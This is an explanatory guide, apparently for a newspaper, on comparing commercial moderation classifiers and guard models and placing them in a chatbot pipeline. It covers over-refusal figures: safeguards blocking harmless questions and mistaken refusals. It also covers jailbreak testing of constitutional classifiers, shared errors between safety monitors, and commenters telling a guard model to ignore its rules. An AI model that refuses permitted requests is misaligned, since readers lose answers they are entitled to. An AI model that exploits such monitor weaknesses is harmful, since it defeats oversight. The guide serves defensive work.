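OpenAI's thirteen categories fall into six families: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. OpenAI's *Moderation* limits hate to attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability. Hostility towards other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment. None of the categories covers profanity, so a site that bans swearing also needs a word list.

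The self-harm categories distinguish between content that promotes or depicts self-harm, statements of intent, and instructions. A forum could use these categories to remove instructions and to put users who express intent in touch with someone who can help.

The scores represent the model's confidence. A site can set its own thresholds, but may need to recalibrate them when OpenAI upgrades the model. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a dated version, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, alongside the `latest` name. Requesting the dated version should protect a site from unannounced changes for as long as OpenAI keeps that version running.

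OpenAI reports that its latest update improved accuracy across forty languages compared with the previous model. Accuracy may still be poor in some of them, so a site has to test the languages its readers use.

### Azure AI Content Safety

Microsoft's service sorts harmful text into hate and fairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Each category gets a severity level from 0 to 7, based on how serious the consequences of showing the text would be, so a site can allow mild violence and hold serious violence. The service doesn't return a confidence score, so the site can't choose to hold more of the doubtful cases at a given level.

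A forum that automatically rejected everything rated self-harm level 2 or above could block people asking for help. Microsoft's published example for level 3 is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice.

In the hate category, the description of level 2 covers positive statements about identity groups and statements that protect them, while level 3 covers prejudice and stereotypes. A site would normally want to allow level 2 text and review level 3 text, but developers can also request a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges the two levels. A site that needs to separate them should request the full scale. It should also test level 2, because Microsoft's example for that level, "I hate you", doesn't match the description.

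Microsoft trained and tested the text models on Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Japanese and Portuguese. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* says they can work in many other languages, but quality may vary. Developers have to split texts longer than 10,000 characters. The free tier accepts five requests a second and the standard tier accepts 1,000 every ten seconds, and both are fast enough for a newspaper's comments.

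The tighter limit on Microsoft's free tier is the monthly allowance of 5,000 text records, which is less than half a day's comments for a site that receives 11,000 a day. A record holds up to 1,000 characters. For the paid tier, Microsoft refers customers to its price calculator. Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a vendor's guide to Azure costs, gives a rate of $0.38 per 1,000 records. At that rate, 330,000 short comments a month would cost about $125, but a buyer should confirm the price with Microsoft.

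According to Turbo360, Microsoft now markets the service as part of its Foundry platform. Foundry's guardrails use the same four categories, with severity levels named safe, low, medium and high. The service is separate from the older Azure Content Moderator, which, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, gives yes-or-no classifications and has AI classifiers that work only in English. When Microsoft releases a new version of the Content Safety interface, the previous version can be deprecated after 90 days, so someone at the newspaper has to watch for notices.

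### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines misconduct as seeking or providing information about crime, fraud or harming people.

In the original version, the service rates its confidence in each category as none, low, medium or high, and the developer chooses a filter strength. The strength names can mislead, because a low-strength filter blocks only high-confidence matches, while a high-strength filter also blocks medium- and low-confidence ones (AWS, *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). The filter can either block a text or only report what it found.

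On 16 June 2026, AWS added a second option, the `InvokeGuardrailChecks` API (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). It returns scores from 0 to 1 and never blocks anything itself. The developer sets the threshold and chooses the response, for example blocking a text, trying again or sending it to a person (AWS, *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*).

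The new score is called `severityScore`, but AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* defines a higher score as a stronger match to the category. So it may not rank texts by harm the way Azure's levels do. A developer can check this with pairs of sentences like Google's two about the robot.

Language support in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails depends on the tier. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists only English, French and Spanish for the Classic tier's content filters. The Standard tier covers about 80 languages, but AWS tuned the models for only 17 and tested the rest. AWS warns that guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages, so a German forum on the Classic tier would have little protection. The Standard tier also requires a setting that lets AWS process text in other regions, so a site should check whether its privacy rules allow this.

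AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists prices per text unit of up to 1,000 characters. The original content filters cost $0.15 per 1,000 units, and the new interface's content check costs $0.07. Screening 330,000 short comments a month would therefore cost about $50 or $23. In the new interface, detecting attempts to manipulate a model costs another $0.08 per 1,000 units, for a total of $0.15, but a newspaper that only screens reader comments can leave that check out.

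### One sentence under four sets of definitions

Microsoft gives "Some people just need to be slapped" as an example of violence at level 3. Suppose a reader posts this sentence as a comment under the article about the library. The table shows how the comment fits each provider's written definitions. Apart from Microsoft's published level, the entries are interpretations of those definitions, not results from the services.

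| Service | Clear match | Possible match |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Toxic | Violent, insult |
| OpenAI | None | Violence, harassment |
| Azure | Violence, level 3 | None |
| Amazon | None | Violence, insults |

OpenAI's violence category covers content that depicts death, violence or injury, but this sentence recommends a slap without depicting one. Amazon's category requires a threat or the glorification of violence, and it is debatable whether approving of slapping people glorifies violence. Harassment and insults usually need a target, and "some people" could mean the councillors or nobody in particular.

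A factual report of a stabbing outside the library depicts violence, so it fits the definitions from OpenAI and Google Cloud. It doesn't threaten anyone or glorify the attack, so it doesn't fit Amazon's. A developer who switches from OpenAI to Amazon and keeps a rule against "violence" would therefore change what the site bans, even if both classifiers applied their definitions perfectly.

The categories can't be matched by name. A newspaper should start from its own rules, decide which categories provide evidence that each rule has been broken, and leave a rule to moderators or another tool if no category fits.

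### How guard models use a written policy

A guard model can apply the newspaper's rule directly. It takes a written policy, the conversation, and an instruction that identifies the message to judge, and then writes a verdict.

Suppose the policy bans encouraging violence against an identifiable person but allows angry figures of speech. On its own, the sentence about slapping might be acceptable. If it is a reply to a comment that names the council leader, "some people" probably refers to that person, and the model could reasonably flag it as a breach. If the policy instead banned all approval of violence, the sentence would break it with or without that context.

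The best-known guard models handle the verdict differently. Meta's Llama Guard reads a list of harm categories and answers "safe" or "unsafe", adding the codes of any categories the text violates. Google's ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a policy. Software can turn the probabilities of those two answers into a score:

s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. A site can set a threshold on this score, but a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that 75% of such comments break the policy. The site has to use labelled comments to find the actual percentage.

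OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model that works through a policy written by the developer before giving a verdict. Developers can also specify the form of the answer. The model's written reasoning can help moderators find a vague rule, for example if it keeps treating "identifiable person" as including whole professions. However, the reasoning doesn't prove how the model reached its verdict.

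### What a custom policy gains and costs

A custom policy lets a site change its rules without collecting new training data. A newspaper could allow harsher language about elected officials during an election, then test the new wording the same day. It could also explain in the policy that its readers use some reclaimed words among themselves.

The model may not follow such an explanation reliably, as Chance and Chang's audit showed. Meta trained Llama Guard on a specific list of harms, so a policy far from that list is harder for it to apply. OpenAI has cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

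The cost is modest for a newspaper. Suppose each request contains a 1,000-token policy and 100 tokens of comment and context, and produces 200 tokens of reasoning and verdict. For 330,000 comments a month, that is 363 million input tokens and 66 million output tokens. The table uses AWS's US prices.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
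| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | $0.07 | $0.20 | $39 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | $0.15 | $0.60 | $94 |

A 5,000-token policy would raise the smaller model's bill to about $131, because the model has to process the whole policy with every comment. The bill would still be small compared with moderators' wages.

Delay and testing are more serious drawbacks. A reasoning model has to write many tokens before it reaches a verdict, while an ordinary classifier returns its scores in one step. A policy change can also alter verdicts it wasn't meant to affect, so the site has to rerun its labelled comments after every change. Commenters may also tell the guard model to ignore the rules, so the test set should include such attempts.

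### What independent comparisons found

*Lost in Moderation*, the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, is one of the most useful comparisons because it measured both missed hate speech and wrongly flagged speech. The researchers sent about five million queries, based on four datasets, to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also varied the groups named in sentences to see how the scores changed.

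OpenAI's and Amazon's services performed slightly better than the others overall. All five services missed too much implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Perspective's poor result on ToxiGen was therefore a severe case of a weakness that all five had.

The services also flagged too much harmless text, including reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, which argues against hate and often quotes it. A newspaper that lowered its threshold to catch more coded hate could therefore silence more of the people being targeted.

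The audit is better evidence about these kinds of error than about which service to buy now. It ended in August 2024 and predates OpenAI's current model. It tested Amazon Comprehend, which is a different product from Bedrock Guardrails, and the new Guardrails interface didn't exist until nearly two years later.

Updates can make a large difference to a moderation model's performance. OpenAI reports that adding 69,000 selected synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier model raised the average area under its precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI measured this itself, but a gain of this size could easily change the ranking of services that scored close together in an audit.

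Chance and Chang's 2026 comparison is more recent but much narrower. It is strong evidence that sites shouldn't trust the classifiers with reclaimed language, but it reveals little about threats, spam or ordinary insults.

The same study shows why a comparison should measure both missed harm and false flags. A tool that flagged every post in the study would rank first if only missed harm counted, because it would catch all the derogatory posts. But only 41% of its flags would be correct, because the other posts used reclaimed language.

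A newspaper can't choose a service from these two studies alone, because neither has the mix of comments that a local news site receives. Hartmann and colleagues' datasets include machine-written sentences, and Chance and Chang chose posts for the slurs they contained. Both studies are still good sources of difficult test cases.

### How to choose a service

1. **Write the policy.** State what the site removes, what it sends to a moderator and what it allows even if some readers object. Include examples close to the line, such as quoted slurs, jokes about violence and insults aimed at officials. Have two moderators apply the draft separately to 100 comments. If they disagree on 20, rewrite the unclear rules before blaming a classifier for the same disagreements.

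2. **Make a shortlist.** Exclude services that don't support the site's languages, can't process data where the site needs it, or have no category for an important rule. Include a guard model if the policy depends on context or unusual exceptions. Record the exact model version and settings for each candidate.

3. **Build a labelled sample.** The 2,000 random comments described earlier are a good start, but 5% abuse gives only about 100 abusive ones. Add more examples of rare and serious breaches in a separate set, which can measure missed harm without distorting the site's overall precision. Use half the comments to choose thresholds and the rest to compare the candidates.

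4. **Compare at equal false-positive rates.** Suppose the comparison half of a larger sample has 100 abusive comments and 1,900 acceptable ones. Service A returns severity levels, and service B returns confidence scores. The counts are invented.

| | A, level 2 and above | A, level 4 and above | B at 0.5 | B at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable but flagged | 95 (5%) | 19 (1%) | 57 (3%) | 19 (1%) |
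| Abusive and flagged | 70 | 35 | 62 | 48 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, service B catches 48 abusive comments and service A catches 35. Service A looks better if the newspaper compares its level 2 with service B's threshold of 0.5, because service A then catches 70 abusive comments and service B catches 62, but service A also flags more acceptable comments. Service A has few possible thresholds, so the tester should adjust service B's threshold until the two false-positive rates match.

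Measuring false positives for the whole rule is more useful than measuring them for each category, because errors from different categories can add up. If a site checks four categories and each wrongly flags a different 1% of acceptable comments, the site wrongly flags 4% of them in total.

5. **Check whether the difference could be chance.** Look at the abusive comments that only one service caught. If B caught 20 that A missed, and A caught 7 that B missed, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time between equally good services. A split of 4 to 2 would be no basis for a decision.

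6. **Test languages and groups separately.** Measure missed abuse and wrongly flagged comments in each language, in each dialect and for each group that readers often discuss. Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If a service flags none of 100 acceptable comments in Czech, its true false-positive rate could still be about 3%. With none in 300, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Don't let a good English average compensate for a service that fails in Czech.

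7. **Read the errors before deciding.** Two services with the same totals can make very different mistakes. If one misses mild insults and the other misses threats, choose the one whose errors moderators and user reports can catch more easily. Keep the results for the runner-up, so the newspaper has somewhere to start if its chosen service changes or closes.

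## Placing the checks in a generative AI pipeline

Once the newspaper has chosen a moderation service, it has to decide where to use it in the chatbot that answers readers' questions about local news. A sensible order is:

1. Check the reader's prompt.
2. Generate an answer with the watermark on.
3. Check the answer, together with the prompt.
4. Deliver the answer, generate another, refuse, or send the case to a person.

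### Checking the prompt

The chatbot can wait for the prompt check before starting the model, or run both at once and hold back the answer until the check finishes. Waiting delays every answer. Running both at once avoids most of the delay but wastes the answers to blocked prompts. If the check blocks 1% of prompts, the newspaper pays for 1% of its answers without using them, which is a reasonable price for a faster chatbot.

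A prompt is often weaker evidence of harm than an answer. A reader who asks whether a rumour about vaccines is true has to repeat it, and a filter may block the question before the model can correct the rumour. The newspaper should therefore block only the most clearly harmful prompts, although it will then pay for some answers it later refuses. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a blocked prompt incurs only the charge for evaluating it, while an answer stopped partway also incurs a charge for the tokens already generated.

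Developers can first run a check without letting it block anything. AWS calls this detect mode, and *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends it for finding false positives before launch. Microsoft offers a similar "annotate only" setting, but customers need approval to use it. Harmful text gets through in these modes, so they suit a test with the newspaper's own staff, or a new classifier running alongside one that already blocks.

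### Checking the answer

The software adds the watermark as it samples each token, so watermarking needs no separate pass. The answer check then runs on the finished text. It should also include the prompt, because an answer in coded language can look harmless without the message that set up the code.

Anthropic tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a classifier that read both sides of the conversation cut successful attempts by more than half but increased the computation needed for the checks by 50%. The reduction in successful attempts is less certain than the increase in computation. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. At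 the old rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, and chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five.

If the check flags an answer, the newspaper has several options.

| Action | When it suits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver and log | The score is only slightly above the threshold and the possible harm is mild | Some harmful answers reach readers |
| Generate another answer | The question is harmless but the answer isn't | More computation and a longer wait |
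| Refuse | The prompt asks for something harmful, or the second answer also fails | Frustrates readers who asked a harmless question |
| Send to a person | The case is serious or the rules are unclear | Staff time, and no immediate answer |

When the check flags an answer, the chatbot should retry only once. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful answer half the time, and the check catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the chatbot refuses after the first flag, the reader gets a harmful answer 5% of the time. One retry raises this to 7.3%, and unlimited retries raise it to 9.2%, because each retry gives the check another chance to miss a harmful answer. With a Gumbel-max watermark, retrying is also pointless unless the chatbot changes the prompt, because the same prompt produces the same answer.

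### One million answers

Suppose the chatbot writes one million answers and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are harmful. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 4,500 harmful answers and wrongly flags 9,950 harmless ones. If the software refused all 14,450 flagged answers, 69% of the refusals would be mistakes. If moderators read the flagged answers instead, at half a minute each, they would need about 120 hours.

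A second, slower check can examine only the flagged answers. Suppose it recognises 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the first check's. The last column shows what happens if the newspaper also lowers the first check's threshold, so that this check catches 97% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| | First check alone | Both checks | Both checks, lower first threshold |
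|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the second check | – | 14,450 | 54,600 |
| Harmful and flagged | 4,500 | 4,275 | 4,608 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9,950 | 498 | 2,488 |
| Harmful but missed | 500 | 725 | 392 |
| Precision | 31% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the second check removes most of the false flags but increases the number of missed harmful answers from 500 to 725. It can't catch harmful answers that the first check let through, and it wrongly clears some that the first check flagged. With the lower first threshold, the two checks together miss fewer harmful answers than the first check alone and wrongly flag a quarter as many harmless ones. More false positives from the first check are acceptable because a flag now leads to the second check instead of a refusal. However, the slow second check then has to read 5.5% of all answers instead of 1.4%.

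### Why two checks make the same mistakes

The 90% precision in the table depends on the two checks making unrelated errors. But both might wrongly flag a court report that quotes a threat. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two prompts to the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and that in the extreme case the second check adds only delay.

Suppose the second check simply repeats the first one's verdict on 30% of flagged answers and judges the others independently. The share of harmless flagged answers that it wrongly confirms is then

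0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 33.5%

With the original first threshold, 3,333 harmless answers would remain flagged instead of 498, and precision would be 57% instead of 90%.

Shared errors also weaken a system that blocks a text if either check flags it. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of harmful actions by AI agents. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The errors of a set of fixed rules and one judge were close to independent. The two judges' errors may overlap partly because some cases are hard for any model.

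Using different kinds of check should therefore help. OpenAI trains its model to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains the classifiers that monitor it separately, to reduce the overlap in their errors, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Separate training doesn't guarantee independence, so the newspaper should run both checks on the same labelled answers and count the errors they share.

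The second check also needs an accuracy test, because a slower model can still make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% for the larger version of that guard model on two public moderation datasets. The smaller version scored 82.9% and 79.9%, so a newspaper has little reason to pay for the larger one unless it performs better on the newspaper's own text.

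### What layered checks cost in practice

In one of Anthropic's two-stage systems, the first classifier read everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a second one. Each first-stage check cost about a third as much as a second-stage check, so the first stage's share of the total was

(1/3) / (1/3 + 0.10) ≈ 77%

Most further savings therefore had to come from the first stage. Anthropic replaced it with a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the model already computes while processing text. According to UNU, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

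Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 23.7% and 0.38% for the company's first classifiers. The system looks mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a newspaper shouldn't expect such a low refusal rate from a filter for insults, threats and self-harm.

Google DeepMind used a probe differently for cyberattack requests to Gemini. The probe passes prompts that score low, flags those that score high, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), this combination had a lower error rate than either method alone when it sent 8% of prompts to the language model, though the margins of error were wide. Another version still did better than the language model alone, with about one-fiftieth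 of the computation. Sending only uncertain cases to the language model takes less computation than sending every flag to a second check, but it leaves the probe's mistakes uncorrected when the score is clearly high or low.

A wider uncertain band can slow the pipeline. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested margins of 0.05 and 0.15 in a multi-stage pipeline. The wider margin hardly changed accuracy on four of five datasets. On the toxicity data, it sent most texts to the slowest stage and raised the delay from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds. The threshold there was only 0.15, so the wider band probably included the low scores that most harmless texts receive.

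A newspaper that uses a hosted model can't install a probe because it can't access the model's internal numbers. It can run a small classifier first and then a guard model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the same arrangement inside the company, where safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches.

Stronger safeguards can also block more legitimate questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The newspaper should measure both rates in the same way, although most questions about local news are easier to classify than test questions about biology.

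### Checking an answer as the model writes it

Many chatbots stream their answers, so a check may have to run on unfinished text. Microsoft and AWS both offer two ways to do this. By default, their software collects a chunk of the answer, checks it and then shows it. In asynchronous mode, the reader sees each word immediately while the check runs in the background.

Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and asynchronous checking for uses such as internal tools whose software can remove text already on the screen. Microsoft promises that its asynchronous filter will send a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, but a short answer could be complete by then, and the reader may have copied it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* adds that asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information. The newspaper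 should use the default, especially if its chatbot might reveal a private address or telephone number.

The size of each chunk also affects how long the reader waits and how many checks are needed. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, a guide to connecting a gateway to Amazon's service, uses 50 tokens as an example. At 20 milliseconds a token, the reader would wait one second for the first 50-token chunk, or four seconds for a 200-token chunk, plus the time for the check. A 500-token answer would need ten checks with the smaller chunks and three with the larger ones.

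A harmful instruction can also span two chunks, so each check should include the earlier text. For a 500-token answer, a classifier that reprocesses the whole text after every 50 tokens handles 50 + 100 + … + 500 = 2,750 tokens, 5.5 times the length of the answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes this repeated work and also reports that classifiers trained on complete answers tend to stop harmful ones late. It proposes a classifier that runs alongside the model and classifies each new token, trained on 29,000 exchanges with labels for individual tokens.

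*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, a classifier trained to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer would be. Its F1 score was 88.2% on prompts and 81.9% on streamed answers. The tests used different texts, so the gap can't be attributed to streaming alone. Still, the newspaper can't assume that a classifier's results on finished answers apply to fragments.

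OpenAI applies a third method to higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra. If a classifier detects a worrying pattern in the model's internal activity, the software pauses the stream while a separate check tests whether the text is harmful. Readers have to wait only if their answers trigger the classifier.

### When the moderation service is down

If Microsoft's filter fails or takes too long, the answer goes through unfiltered with a `content_filter_error` code in the response. A developer whose software ignores the code won't know that the check didn't run. Other software can block the request instead. For example, API7, which makes gateway software, shows a setting that does this if Amazon's service fails or takes more than two seconds.

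Suppose the service is down for 1,000 of the million answers. Letting them through would leave about five harmful answers unchecked, while blocking them would deny about 995 readers a harmless answer. Five is few compared with the 500 that the first check misses when it is working, so letting answers through can be reasonable when the likely harm is a rude remark. Doing so is a poor policy when the risk is dangerous instructions, because one answer could do serious harm and people might notice the outage and exploit it.

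The newspaper could keep a small classifier on its own servers as a backup, refuse sensitive subjects during an outage and screen the other unchecked answers later. It should also base the time limit on the slowest checks. If 1% of checks exceed the limit, 10,000 of the million answers will go unchecked even if the service never goes down.

### Keeping the watermark through moderation

Moderation can weaken the watermark. If the check flags one rude sentence and a model without watermarking rewrites the whole answer, the rewrite solves the moderation problem, but the answer might no longer be marked as required.

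It is safer to ask the original model for a new answer with the watermark on. If the newspaper prefers to rewrite with a second model, that model should add a watermark too. Small corrections, such as replacing a telephone number, affect the watermark less. Stopping a stream early keeps the watermark but may leave too little text to test reliably.

The log should record the watermark result and the harm score separately, because neither can replace the other. If a reader posts one of the chatbot's answers as a comment, the comment still needs moderation, since the check on the chatbot's output may have missed something or the reader may have added an insult.

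### Harm across several messages

A reader might ask when the council leader will visit the library, which entrance officials use and when the building closes. A journalist could ask the same questions. They look threatening if the reader wrote earlier about wanting to hurt the council leader, but a check that reads one message at a time can't take that earlier message into account. Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, says the guardrails in its no-code chat apps evaluate only the last message.

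Rereading the whole conversation each time uses more tokens. In a conversation of 20 messages with 200 tokens each, checking every message once takes 4,000 tokens, while rereading everything after each message takes 42,000. A compromise is to check each message alone and the full conversation after every fifth one, which takes 14,000. The newspaper should also check the full conversation as soon as any message gets a borderline score.

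Some harm appears only across separate conversations. OpenAI has a safeguard called safety context that combines warning signs from several of them. This requires keeping records about users, so the newspaper would have to decide which warning signs it needs and how long to store them. OpenAI also lets businesses that use its API attach a safety identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole chatbot.

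Suspending accounts based on flag counts alone would punish frequent users. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 200 harmless messages has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least three flags, even if the errors are independent. A person should read the flagged messages in context before suspending an account.

### Appeals and monitoring

A reader who gets a refusal should be told that an automatic check caused it and be able to ask for a review. The reviewer needs the conversation, the rule, the score and the classifier's version. A guard model's written reasoning can also help, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* presents it as a way for staff to audit decisions. The reviewer should still apply the newspaper's policy directly. If the appeal succeeds, the chatbot should answer the question, and staff should add the case to the test set.

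Appeals reveal only some false flags, because many readers will give up or rephrase the question. They reveal almost nothing about missed harm, since people who get what they wanted don't appeal. A random sample would also find little missed harm. With the first check alone, 2,000 delivered answers would contain about one harmful answer. If 400 of the 500 missed answers are among the 20,000 that scored just below the threshold, a sample of 1,000 from that group would contain about 20 harmful answers, enough for a rough estimate. The newspaper should still sample some low-scoring answers, because the most serious misses may be there.

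The newspaper also needs to watch for drift, a change in the classifier's performance as the model, the readers or the service changes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did worse on long ones. If the newspaper starts letting readers paste in whole council reports, it should repeat its tests.

A rise in the number of flags can have very different causes. In the table, the true-positive rate stays at 90%.

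| | Usual month | More harmful answers | Worse classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Flags per million | 14,450 | 18,900 | 19,425 |
| Precision | 31% | 48% | 23% |

The last two columns have almost the same number of flags but need different responses. If harmful answers have become more common, the newspaper should look for the cause in its model or its users' requests. If the classifier has got worse, raising the threshold or returning to an earlier version may help. Reading 200 randomly chosen flags would distinguish these cases, because it measures precision to within about 7 percentage points.

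The monthly control set described earlier can show whether the service itself has changed. A new version needs the same trial on live traffic as a new service. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% flag rate this way. The newspaper should also record outages, slow checks and successful appeals separately for each language, since a fault that affects only German readers may barely change the overall figures.
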